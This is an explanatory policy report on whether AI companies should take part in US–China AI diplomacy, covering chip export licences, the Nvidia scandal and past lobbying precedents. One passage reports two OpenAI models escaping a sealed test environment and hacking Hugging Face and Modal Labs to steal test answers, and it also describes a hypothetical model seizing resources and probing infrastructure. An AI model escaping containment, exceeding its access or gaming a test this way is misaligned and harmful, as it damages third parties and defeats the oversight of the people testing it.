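According to The News International, the order at the leaders' table, anticlockwise from Trump, was Melania Trump, Musk, Lisa Su of AMD and her husband, Huang and his wife, Cook, Peng and then Xi. No other outlet cited here gives the full order. If this is right, all four executives at the table ran or chaired companies that made physical products and had large interests in China. Altman, Pichai and Zuckerberg sat elsewhere, as did Vice President JD Vance.

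According to the article's subheading, AI safety and the chip trade dominated "the table talk", but the article quotes no conversation and names no witness. Wang (2026), in *Trump and Xi Meet Ahead of State Dinner With Top A.I. Leaders*, reported that both presidents had mentioned AI in their opening remarks earlier that day. AI may well have come up again over dinner, but a seating plan can't show that it did.

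A more businesslike meeting may also have been planned. Six days before the dinner, *AI titans to attend Xi White House dinner* (Gold, 2026) reported discussions about a separate White House meeting with the heads of AI companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson had mentioned it, but his office declined to give details. That meeting would have been between the US government and its own industry, but it could have influenced what American officials told the Chinese.

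### What the guests wanted

Companies seldom publish what they ask of a president, so the best evidence of what most guests asked for is their public statements and the business they are in.

Nvidia and AMD wanted Washington to let them sell AI chips in China, and they needed Beijing to let customers buy them. Micron, which makes memory chips, had a grievance against China because in 2023 the country's internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron products.

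Apple and Tesla depend on China for both manufacturing and sales. Tesla's Shanghai factory produces nearly half of the cars the company sells worldwide, The News International reports. Apple assembles many of its devices in China and imports them into the United States, so it has reason to want low American tariffs and calm relations. Amazon no longer competes for Chinese consumers as it once did, but it ships goods through three Chinese ports.

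Some guests had reason to want less trade with China. Mary Barra, the chief executive of General Motors, was at the dinner. A week earlier, trade groups for major carmakers, suppliers and dealers had written to Trump, asking him to keep Chinese car companies from selling, importing or building vehicles in the United States. Trump had said he was open to Chinese factories that hired American workers.

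The developers disagreed about rules for AI models. Altman had called for shared industry standards, including agreed triggers for slowing development. Zuckerberg had argued that labs could be trusted to set their own pace. Musk had suggested that the United States and China review each other's model testing. Stan reported that Beijing had already dismissed the industry's proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering.

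Public accounts mention no specific request from Google or Microsoft, though both had a general interest in how either country might regulate AI. The New York Times also reported that American business leaders were wondering whether Chinese models, whose developers publish the underlying calculations, could eventually overtake American ones. That concern gives an American developer a reason to follow the talks closely even if it sells nothing in China.

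### Visits to Chinese ministers

American executives also meet Chinese officials on trips without a US president. In April 2025 Huang went to Beijing at the invitation of the China Council for the Promotion of International Trade, a state-backed trade body, and met its chairman, Ren Hongbin. Huang returned in July and met Wang Wentao, the commerce minister. Cook met the industry minister, Li Lecheng, in Beijing that October and promised to increase Apple's investment in China.

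An executive's meeting with a Chinese minister has a more definite purpose than a banquet. They discuss the executive's company, which the minister's department may regulate. The ministry usually issues a short statement, but it is the host's own account. In a typical one, the minister welcomes foreign investment and the executive promises more of it. The statement may omit any discussion of a stalled approval or an awkward American rule.

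A visiting executive has no authority to negotiate for Washington and, unlike a diplomat, is not obliged to report back to it. Huang, who met Trump and Wang Wentao within about a week in July 2025, could have described each government's mood to the other. There is no public evidence that either government asked him to, and he had an obvious commercial reason for both meetings.

### Nvidia's export licences

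Nvidia's dealings with both governments over two chips, the H20 and the H200, are the best-documented case of a company with business at stake in these meetings. Nvidia designed the H20 for China and made it weaker than its best products to comply with earlier US limits. The H200 is considerably more powerful.

In early April 2025 Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, which stopped sales. According to The News International, the restriction cost Nvidia $2.5 billion in lost sales and $4.5 billion in inventory.

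The US government changed course in July. Huang met Trump on 10 July, and on 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant H20 licences. In August Trump confirmed the unusual condition that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Chinese regulators were questioning the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it, so Nvidia gained little business from the change.

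On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 a Commerce Department rule replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review. Washington then cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to Stan. That would allow roughly 750,000 chips in all.

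At first Nvidia shipped none of the chips, and in July 2026 a US trade official still put the number for China and Hong Kong together at "very few". Chinese customs was still blocking the chips when Stan wrote on 19 September, five days before the state dinner. An American licence permits a sale, but the buyer also needs Beijing's consent, and Beijing wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips.

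The timing of Huang's meetings and travel does not clearly explain these decisions. A dinner with Trump's circle came just before a restriction, while a meeting with Trump came just before a reopening. After his trip to Beijing in May 2026, hardly any chips shipped for four months. The two governments were also bargaining over tariffs and rare earths for much of this period, which could explain several of the decisions without any influence from Nvidia.

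### The Nvidia affair and the Shenzhen summit

In early November 2026, news organisations reported that Huang had had an extramarital relationship with a woman suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. According to CBS News' *Timeline of a scandal*, she was Alice Huang (no relation), who became managing director of Megaspeed International, a data-centre company in Singapore, in 2023. Megaspeed had bought AI chips from Nvidia.

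Nvidia announced an independent investigation on 8 November. Its board expressed confidence in Huang and saw "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets. Two days later the independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, to conduct the investigation. On 11 November The New York Times reported that Huang had also had an affair with an Nvidia executive who reported to him.

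Huang resigned as president, chief executive and director on 12 November, and Nvidia's announcement gives no reason. He had admitted infidelity, according to *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after affair with suspected Chinese spy* (Combs, 2026), but the Associated Press could not independently confirm the reports about either relationship (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, 2026). An affair with a subordinate can end a chief executive's career by itself, so the suspicion about China may not have been the deciding factor.

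The resignation came a week before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Beijing denied that the woman was a spy. In *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, Stan (2026) reports that US officials said before the meeting that Trump did not plan to raise Nvidia or the allegations, and that the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement. Ker Gibbs, a former president of the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai, expected the scandal to "be in the room" anyway. A CNBC reporter at the welcome banquet on 18 November saw little sign of tension over it.

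In Shenzhen, hours before Trump landed, Xi addressed the APEC CEO Summit, a separate event for executives from Asia-Pacific economies. He praised the growth of China's large AI models and start-ups, and called on the region's economies to coordinate more closely on AI. The speech gave executives in the audience no chance to argue their own case to him.

Nvidia had reinstated Huang as chief executive by 1 December, when he spent 12 hours answering questions in private from members of two House committees. Associated Press' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026) reported that he told them he did not believe the woman was a spy. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, had described his alleged conduct as "borderline espionage".

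The most detailed allegations come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a hostile summary that the committee's Republican majority published the evening of the interview. According to the summary, Alice Huang had unmonitored access at least once, in China, to a phone and a computer that held sensitive Nvidia information. Jensen Huang testified that he and Alice Huang were in "sporadic" contact from late 2023 until a few months before the interview. That period covers his 2025 visits to Beijing and probably the May 2026 trip with Trump.

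Access to a device does not prove that anyone copied anything, but the board's reassurance of 8 November is weak evidence that no one did, because the directors gave it on the day they announced their investigation. The committees released the interview transcript on 4 December, a day after Huang testified publicly to a Senate committee, according to ABC News' *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's closed-door testimony released* (2026).

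The Wall Street Journal's *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Marathon Interview With Lawmakers* (2026) described Huang's answers as largely evasive but found that they showed a close relationship with the White House. According to the committee's summary, Huang was unaware that the Chinese military used Nvidia chips and repeatedly said he would defer to the government on military uses. If that is accurate, a president who hears from Huang about chip sales to China needs advice on the military risks from someone else.

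## The case for giving companies a seat

People who argue for company involvement in talks with China mostly want technical staff from frontier developers, rather than chief executives, to join unofficial dialogues or advise the officials who run the formal ones. They argue that these employees know what unreleased models can do, and that their employers would have to carry out most of what the governments agree to. Unofficial participants can also keep talking when governments do not, and can explore an idea without committing a state to it.

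### What developers know

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls frontier AI the first technology of its importance that governments neither developed nor incubated. That is a little too strong, since governments funded plenty of the early research, but the difference matters in practice. An American arms negotiator could take a question about warheads to a government weapons laboratory, whereas a negotiator with a question about an unreleased model has to start with the company training it.

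Xu and Sun made this argument in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, soon after the official Geneva talks of May 2024. They wrote that scientists and industry leaders have the expertise to identify, predict and deal with safety problems, and can examine how a system behaves in a particular use. They worried that a dialogue full of diplomats and soldiers would concentrate on geopolitics, and expected technical participants to move it towards solvable problems. Their examples of possible joint research were algorithmic bias and deepfakes, which are among the less sensitive subjects the two countries could choose.

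In 2025 Sandia National Laboratories also recommended bringing more people from industry into Track 1.5 and Track II talks. Its paper cites Xu and Sun for the claim that industry is under-represented, so it is not independent evidence, but the National Committee's delegate lists support the claim. Sandia adds that a leading role for industry could ease fears that new rules will stifle innovation or hurt American competitiveness, though a critic could use the same point to object to such a role. Sandia also has an institutional interest in the talks, because it proposes the national laboratories as hosts, including its own Cooperative Monitoring Center, which worked with American and Russian scientists on arms control in the 1990s.

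Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, makes a more modest proposal. Singer calls developers the "foremost experts on the products they are building" and wants the US government to work closely with them, while staying alert to their interests. Part of their job would be to stop officials from accidentally giving away intellectual property or security information. For example, Singer would have the two countries compare how they organise safety tests, but not the specialist biological knowledge that developers feed into some models. A company adviser in Washington could help officials make that distinction without meeting a Chinese official.

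Technical experts may achieve little if only one side sends them. Asia Society blames the collapse of the 2024 Geneva channel mainly on its generalist staff, but Singer says the Americans brought technical experts and the Chinese did not. If Singer is right, a few OpenAI engineers would have changed little in Geneva unless a Chinese developer had sent engineers too.

### Who would carry out an agreement

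If the two governments agreed that every advanced model should be tested for biological weapons risk before release, officials would write the rule, but developers would have to carry it out and hold back any model that failed. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, but Asia Society points out that the center has no control over their release. A delegate from a developer could tell negotiators early that a proposed test is impractical, or that the company would refuse to run it.

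Some cooperation might not need an agreement between governments. Castro (2025) argues in *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* that the two countries can work together on technical safety without shared laws. The paper suggests joint research, incident reporting and red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Developers already do a lot of red-teaming, so they could presumably start comparing methods fairly quickly if both governments allowed it.

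All this is a good argument for consulting companies but a weaker one for giving them a seat, because officials can ask a developer before the talks whether a test is practical. A seat helps most when the other side changes its proposal during the meeting and someone has to judge the new version on the spot.

### Talking when governments do not

Official channels between Washington and Beijing have often failed when relations were bad. Karson and Koh, researchers at IAPS, give several examples in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Nobody answered calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was bombed in 1999, or after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China also left a defence telephone link unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022.

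Sandia suggests that unofficial dialogues could be a "stopgap" if competition ended official talks on AI. Track II groups filled that gap after Geneva, but mostly without developers. The 2024 AI summit in Seoul offers better evidence about companies. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the companies' pledges there, even though China did not join the governments' statement.

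A company's freedom to talk still depends on its government. In mid-2026 the US government used export rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the restrictions took Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, out of service for several weeks. After that, a developer's lawyers might well advise against sending anyone to meet Chinese researchers, while a professor with no model to protect would have less to worry about.

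Xu and Sun also value the flexibility of Track II, where people from industry can look for common ground on norms and technical safeguards, even on sensitive subjects. An idea can fail there without harming any minister. A current employee has an advantage over a professor because the employer can try out a promising safety practice without waiting for either government. However, Chinese participants may be unsure whether an executive with friends in the White House is speaking for it.

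### How a warning would reach the other government

The incident channel agreed in September 2026 is a good test of how much diplomacy needs companies. Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent* that the United States originally proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promise only "a bilateral communication channel". Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the arrangement has no means of enforcement or verification, so either government could choose not to report an incident.

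An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 shows that the information would have to come from companies. During a cybersecurity test, two of OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed environment, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test answers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself and reported it to law enforcement. By Nolan's account, it did so days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own testing. OpenAI's agents also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

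The table shows the path a warning would take from the first sign of trouble to Beijing if an American model escaped in the same way and began attacking power companies in both countries. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, EconoTimes reported, so the agencies in the table are ones that Karson and Koh suggest.

| Step | Who acts | Does it need the developer? |
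|---|---|---|
| 1. Somebody notices the attack | The developer or a victim | No |
| 2. Investigators trace it to a model under test | The developer | Yes |
| 3. Engineers stop the model and work out what it can do | The developer, perhaps with CAISI | Yes |
| 4. The US government learns which model is responsible | The developer tells CAISI | Yes |
| 5. Officials decide whether to warn China | The White House and federal agencies | No |
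| 6. Officials send the warning | The State Department contacts China's foreign ministry | No |
| 7. Chinese officials assess it and alert power companies | The Cyberspace Administration of China | No |
| 8. Somebody answers China's technical questions | The developer, through US officials | Yes |

The delay is likely to come early, at the second step. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from members of an American-Chinese dialogue about AI systems that interfere with nuclear command or launch a military cyber operation. Leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. A 2024 Lawfare article described a hypothetical case with similar time pressure, in which a civilian lab's model started acquiring resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. OpenAI needed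 days to connect its models to the Hugging Face breach. A fast line between capitals would help little during those days, or while a company waited for legal advice on what to admit.

Karson and Koh accept that both countries' domestic systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped. They would set up the channel anyway, because waiting for mature systems could take too long. They add that existing lines have their own delays. The defence telephone link, for example, needs 48 hours' notice for a call.

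No step in this example requires a company employee to speak to a Chinese official. The example supports a duty to report and an engineer on call, but not a place in the delegation. Companies could do more while the governments are designing the channel. Karson and Koh want a shared classification of incidents and a standard form for notices. Engineers who have dealt with an escaped model would know which parts of the form a developer could complete in the first hour. An unofficial dialogue would be a good place to test a draft with Chinese engineers.

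Companies could also help set the threshold for sending a warning through the channel. Karson and Koh define an incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The Hugging Face breach probably wouldn't have met that definition, since the victim contained it. Somebody would have to decide whether the channel should also carry warnings about near misses, and developers are most likely to know how often those happen.

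### Which subjects need company knowledge

In 2024 IAPS listed subjects that participants in Track II talks could discuss without leaking sensitive information. Some of these subjects clearly depend on developers, although IAPS didn't sort them by who should attend. For instance, IAPS suggests that participants share lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities, and those lessons come mostly from people who have done such work. Technical safety methods, such as ways to spot a system behaving abnormally, also require people who work on models, though some of those people are at universities.

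Other subjects on the list need companies much less. Regulators can compare national rules, and diplomats and lawyers can discuss new institutions or red lines for AI development. Scientists can use published research to discuss how a catastrophic accident could happen. Publication norms fall in between, because academics can discuss what researchers should keep secret, but developers decide what to publish about their own models.

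The subjects on which developers' expertise is most needed are also among those where it is easiest to reveal too much. IAPS cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements to steer a model's behaviour. Explaining it to a rival could make the rival's models safer but also more useful, including for military purposes. Developers may also fear that their employees will reveal the company's internal progress. IAPS considers discussion of good practice fairly safe as long as participants avoid non-public details. That is probably right, but avoiding those details removes part of the reason for inviting insiders, whose main advantage is their unpublished knowledge.

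Siddiqui and colleagues looked for topics on which the two countries already agreed. In April 2024 they collected 44 American and Chinese documents, including government policies, company white papers and the papers that developers publish with new models. They coded each passage by the risk or policy it discussed, then judged how far the two countries' positions overlapped. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Overlap was strong on the risk that users have too little information about a system, and reliability was another shared concern.

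The study included company documents partly because companies influence national policy through channels such as standards bodies, testimony and staff who move in and out of government. The white papers also show how companies apply regulations in practice. The ratings rest on the researchers' judgement, with no formal measure of coding consistency, and the work predates Trump's return to office. Still, the study shows how much outsiders can learn from published documents. Two governments could compare their rules on informing users without a developer present, but to find out whether a reliability test catches real failures, they would need someone who has used it on a model that failed.

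### What companies and their staff have proposed

On 13 May 2026, hours before Trump met Xi in Beijing, OpenAI said it would support a global body for AI governance, led by the United States and with China as a member. Chris Lehane, its vice-president of global affairs, made the proposal at a press briefing in Washington, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Lehane compared the body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safety standards for nuclear energy and works against the spread of nuclear weapons. One way to create it, which OpenAI had already suggested in Washington, would be to link CAISI with the AI safety institutes that other countries are setting up.

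White House officials had indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI, so Lehane was publicly exploring an idea that the US government had not adopted. Xu and Sun had that kind of freedom in mind, though they wanted people to use it in private meetings. OpenAI also had commercial interests at the summit. It and other American developers were complaining that Chinese rivals used the outputs of their models to build cheaper ones, and Claims Journal listed that dispute as a possible subject for the two governments.

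The other main proposal came from employees. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July, they asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. The signatories feared it could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

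An early version of the list had 1,171 names, and the total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). All these signatories held senior posts at the time:

- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic
- Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer
- Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI
- Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind
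- John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines

The statement is presented as the work of employees and lists no company as an endorser. A note above the signatories' comments says they are personal and don't necessarily represent any company's views. Amodei's signature comes close to an endorsement by Anthropic, since a chief executive can hardly sign as an ordinary member of staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman separately expressed a similar view, telling a podcast after the Hugging Face breach that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios. The statement also won some support in Congress, where Gottheimer (2026), in *STATEMENT*, backed it and called for mandatory rules.

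*Pacing the Frontier* supports the argument about implementation, although it neither mentions China by name nor asks for seats in any talks, and Beijing responded with hostility to the idea of a slowdown. Outside experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone, and that the labs wanted government-backed checks that would hold every company to the same rules. Such checks would have to cover Chinese developers to be of much use, and designing them would take people who know what an inspector could measure during a training run. Schulman wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government got involved.

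### Whether officials or scientists could do it instead

A serious objection to inviting AI companies is that they may not be needed, because governments employ people who test AI models and universities employ people who study them. Asia Society judges that CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has worked with the national laboratories in a top-secret setting to assess whether Anthropic's models could contribute to the spread of nuclear or radiological weapons.

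Outside researchers can produce good results too. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Singer reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the lab's findings as similar to his company's.

The best reply is that companies have access to unreleased models that outsiders may never see. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain models before release, but developers can decline. A review before release can also miss models that a company never intends to release. OpenAI described one of the two models in the Hugging Face breach as an internal research prototype that was never meant for the public. OpenAI's researchers were working with it, but officials who waited for a release would not have seen it. Independent scientists are usually in a weaker position, because they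 can test only what a company has published or agrees to show them.

Government testing is also vulnerable to politics. According to Asia Society, the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, in April 2026, four days into the job, because Burns had worked for Anthropic. Experience at a developer is useful preparation for testing frontier models, so a government that treats it as disqualifying will find it harder to replace company experts with its own. Officials also can't discuss classified test results with their Chinese counterparts, although company staff who took part in the same tests would face the same restriction.

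The argument from access depends on current policy, and Congress could weaken it by giving government evaluators a right to see models during development. OpenAI has asked for part of this. Lehane said at the May briefing that the company wanted Washington to require government researchers to evaluate the most advanced models in a classified setting. As long as access remains voluntary, American officials who discuss unreleased models with China will depend heavily on what developers choose to show them.

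## The case that a seat works as lobbying

Officials who rely on AI developers for information depend on companies that stand to gain or lose from what those officials decide. Critics say this turns a company's seat in talks with China into lobbying, whatever the host calls the meeting. An executive can be honest and well informed and still tell a negotiator mainly what helps the company.

### Whom an executive answers to

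A diplomat who gives up a trade advantage to secure a safety agreement may have done the job well. A chief executive can also decide that a safer industry is worth a few lost sales, but would have to justify that choice to the board and the shareholders as good for the company.

Loyalty to a company can also make an executive wary of offending Beijing. The newsletter Big Technology observed that in interviews Jensen Huang of Nvidia has to balance the US government, China's leadership, his staff, the public and his shareholders. It suggested that this may have kept him from making what it considers the best argument against export controls, that selling American chips everywhere makes AI models more likely to reflect American values. Huang could hardly say so without annoying Chinese officials. If the newsletter is right, an executive with customers in China is a poor choice for a meeting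 where someone has to tell the Chinese side things it doesn't want to hear.

Executives also lack a public mandate, and voters can't remove the head of a chip company for striking a bad bargain with China, as they can a president. In 2015 The Conversation pointed out that Washington has to balance the interests of industries from technology to farming, and that a bargain one industry likes may not suit American business as a whole. Such a bargain may suit the wider public even less.

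The objection that executives lack a mandate applies equally to the professors and retired generals in Track II talks, so it is weaker than it sounds. An elected president can also choose an executive as an adviser and remain answerable for the results. The lack of a mandate matters most when an executive starts to bargain or hints at what Washington might accept. An engineer who explains to American officials how a test works needs no more of a mandate than a weapons scientist does.

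Company staff could also influence which risks the two sides discuss. A developer that keeps its models closed has a good safety reason to raise the danger of open-weight models, because anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. Those models are also cheap competition for the developer. The same company has less reason to suggest a session on what went wrong in its own internal tests. It could steer the agenda this way without saying anything false, and officials new to the field might not notice what was missing. No published account shows a company doing this in a US–China dialogue, though most of the dialogues publish too little for anyone to tell.

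### Access that others lack

In July 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, complained that Huang made time to meet powerful people privately but not to appear publicly before Congress. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026) lists a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, the trip to meet Xi and a private dinner that night with Republican senators. Huang had declined to testify at the committee's public hearing on AI on 11 June. He testified to a Senate committee in December, after news coverage had begun to treat his private life as a national security issue.

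The best evidence of unequal access is Huang's own account. He told House members that Trump had personally negotiated the government's share of the proceeds from Nvidia's H200 sales in China, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. Trump asked for 50%, Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25%. Few exporters could make the president a counter-offer, and nothing in Huang's account suggests that anyone who opposed the sale took part.

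This bargain was between a company and its own government rather than part of US–China talks, but it concerned one of the main disputes between the two countries, and Huang flew to Beijing with Trump five months after the deal became public. It also gave the US government a share of the revenue, so American officials who discuss chips with China now represent a government with a financial interest in the sales. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, had objected to the earlier revenue-sharing deal on the weaker H20 chip, telling the Associated Press that export controls "aren't bargaining chips".

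Access of this kind depends on the president's goodwill. On the day of Huang's private interview with House members, Trump said "we have to let him get back to business", according to *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026). By contrast, *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (Axios, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had fought with the Pentagon and the White House over the government's use of AI.

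At the state dinner in September, the heads of Nvidia and AMD reportedly sat at the leaders' table, while Anthropic, which wants tighter chip controls, had no one on the guest list. Nobody has shown that the disputes explain Anthropic's absence, but the two presidents still dined with companies that wanted to sell chips to China and without a prominent company that opposed those sales.

### Chip sellers and developers want different things

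Technology companies don't have a single position on China. Nvidia's and Anthropic's public arguments show how far apart two of them can be.

Nvidia would gain from looser export controls. In October 2025, Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, and that he couldn't imagine any policymaker thinking this was a good idea (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). Earlier that year, he estimated that the April 2025 restrictions would reduce the company's revenue by $15 billion.

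Huang argues that the controls hurt the United States. In Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*, he says that giving up such a large market speeds up China's efforts to make its own chips, while selling there would spread American technology. He argued for sales again in written remarks to Congress in December 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

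Anthropic asks for nearly the opposite. Its policy paper *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, calls on the US government to stop chip smuggling and to stop Chinese developers from using American chips in foreign data centres. The company also wants action against what it calls distillation attacks, in which Chinese developers use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers and train their own models on them. The paper came out while Trump and Xi were meeting in Beijing, as Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) noted.

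The paper describes two possible versions of 2028. In the one Anthropic prefers, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and Chinese firms don't compete for customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind and sell well abroad because they are cheap. Anthropic says it fears that a Chinese lead would strengthen repression and the Chinese armed forces, and that a close race would push developers everywhere to cut corners on safety. But Anthropic would also have far fewer competitors in the future it prefers.

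The paper does support talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and adds that they are most likely to succeed when the United States is well ahead. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that such a lead necessarily makes AI safer and expects tighter chip controls to undermine cooperation. Ding also accuses Anthropic of using a sense of emergency for its own purposes. AI's rapid progress since then has weakened Ding's scepticism about short timelines, but a company can benefit from a sense of urgency even when it is justified.

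The two companies could also give officials very different impressions with accurate figures. An adviser from Nvidia could cite Fudan University's figure that Chinese chips made up more than 41% of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025, and conclude that the controls are creating a rival. An adviser from Anthropic could cite an estimate in its paper that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Both can be true because the first figure is a share of the Chinese market and the second compares total output. An official who heard only one adviser could easily misjudge how well the controls work.

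The disagreement extends to Chinese models. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), Huang says American companies should "absolutely" be free to use them, while American labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were lobbying Washington to shut them out. Again, each position fits the company's business. Nvidia can still sell the chips that a free model runs on, but that model may take customers from a developer that charges for access.

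Nvidia is a major supplier to both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the three companies share some interests. An agreement that slowed the training of large models would probably reduce Nvidia's sales as well as the developers' growth. Amodei nevertheless signed the July statement calling for ways to pace AI development, which is some evidence that commercial interest doesn't explain everything. A cynic could answer that a slowdown benefits whoever is already ahead. Similarly, Axios reports that critics say Anthropic's and OpenAI's warnings about risk could entrench the two companies' market position.

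### The Seattle forum of 2015

Critics also worry that a foreign government can use executives to convey its wishes to their own government. A well-known example is the US–China Internet Industry Forum, which Microsoft and the Chinese government hosted at Microsoft's campus near Seattle on 23 September 2015. Xi was about to visit President Barack Obama, who was considering sanctions on China over the hacking of American companies.

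The forum was an annual event, but the Chinese asked to hold it during Xi's trip, according to a New York Times story carried by NDTV (2015). Two US officials said the plan annoyed the Obama administration because it departed from the agreed programme for the visit, the Taipei Times (2015) reported. Officials also worried that friendly pictures of Xi with American executives would undercut Obama's complaints about how China treated their companies.

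Attendance may not have been entirely voluntary. The Hill's *China's Silicon Valley power play* reported that Chinese officials had pressed American companies to send their chief executives to what was normally a meeting for middle managers, and had threatened those that refused with regulatory scrutiny. The heads of Google, Facebook and Yahoo had turned down an invitation to Obama's cybersecurity summit that February. One explanation given by many in Silicon Valley was that companies could risk showing displeasure with Washington but not with Beijing.

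More than 200 people attended, and reporters could watch only the first hour (Banse, 2015, *U.S., China Discuss 'Free And Open Internet,' Mostly Behind Closed Doors*). Tim Cook, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos were among the executives who posed for a photograph with Xi.

The American side also used the occasion to raise trade complaints. A deputy commerce secretary took part in the forum, and Penny Pritzker, the commerce secretary, told Xi at a separate round table that Chinese rules and cybertheft were hurting American firms. Dean Garfield, who ran a trade association for technology companies, told the forum that planned Chinese security rules would favour domestic firms. According to NDTV, Garfield was freer to criticise than individual executives because he did not represent a single company. That is an argument for sending association staff to talks on trade, though they would know less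 than an engineer about how an AI model behaves.

The forum shows that Beijing had enough leverage to get chief executives to attend and appear in a photograph. It is much weaker evidence that they took Chinese demands back home, because hardly any company would discuss what happened after the reporters left.

### The embassy's letters of 2021

The Chinese government asked more directly for help in Washington in November 2021, when its embassy there wrote to American executives, companies and business groups urging them to lobby Congress over pending bills, according to *Chinese embassy lobbies U.S. business to oppose China bills* (Martina, 2021). Chinese officials also made the request in meetings. Martina relied on four unnamed sources and the text of one letter.

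The letters named the US Innovation and Competition Act, a large bill to fund American technology, and the Eagle Act, a foreign policy bill. In one letter, quoted by Reuters, the embassy asked recipients to urge members of Congress to "stop touting negative China-related bills". The embassy also warned that companies could lose market share or revenue in China if the legislation passed, which was a serious threat to those that earned a large part of their revenue there.

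This is the clearest of the precedents because the request is in writing, but it doesn't show that anyone complied. *Big business scrambles to avert U.S. Cold War with China* (Bade, 2021), published two months before the letters became public, reported that business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, had been campaigning since the spring against tougher trade and finance rules on China. A lobbyist who opposed a China bill that winter might have been following Beijing's wishes, their employer's or both, and an outsider couldn't have told which.

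The appeal may have backfired. Some recipients worried that lobbying on similar issues later might make them appear to be breaking the law on foreign agents. Senator Todd Young, who sponsored the innovation bill, used the letters to argue for it. In his office's *Chinese Communist Party Lobbies Against Senator Young's Endless Frontier Act* (2021), he said that Xi did not want the bill to become law.

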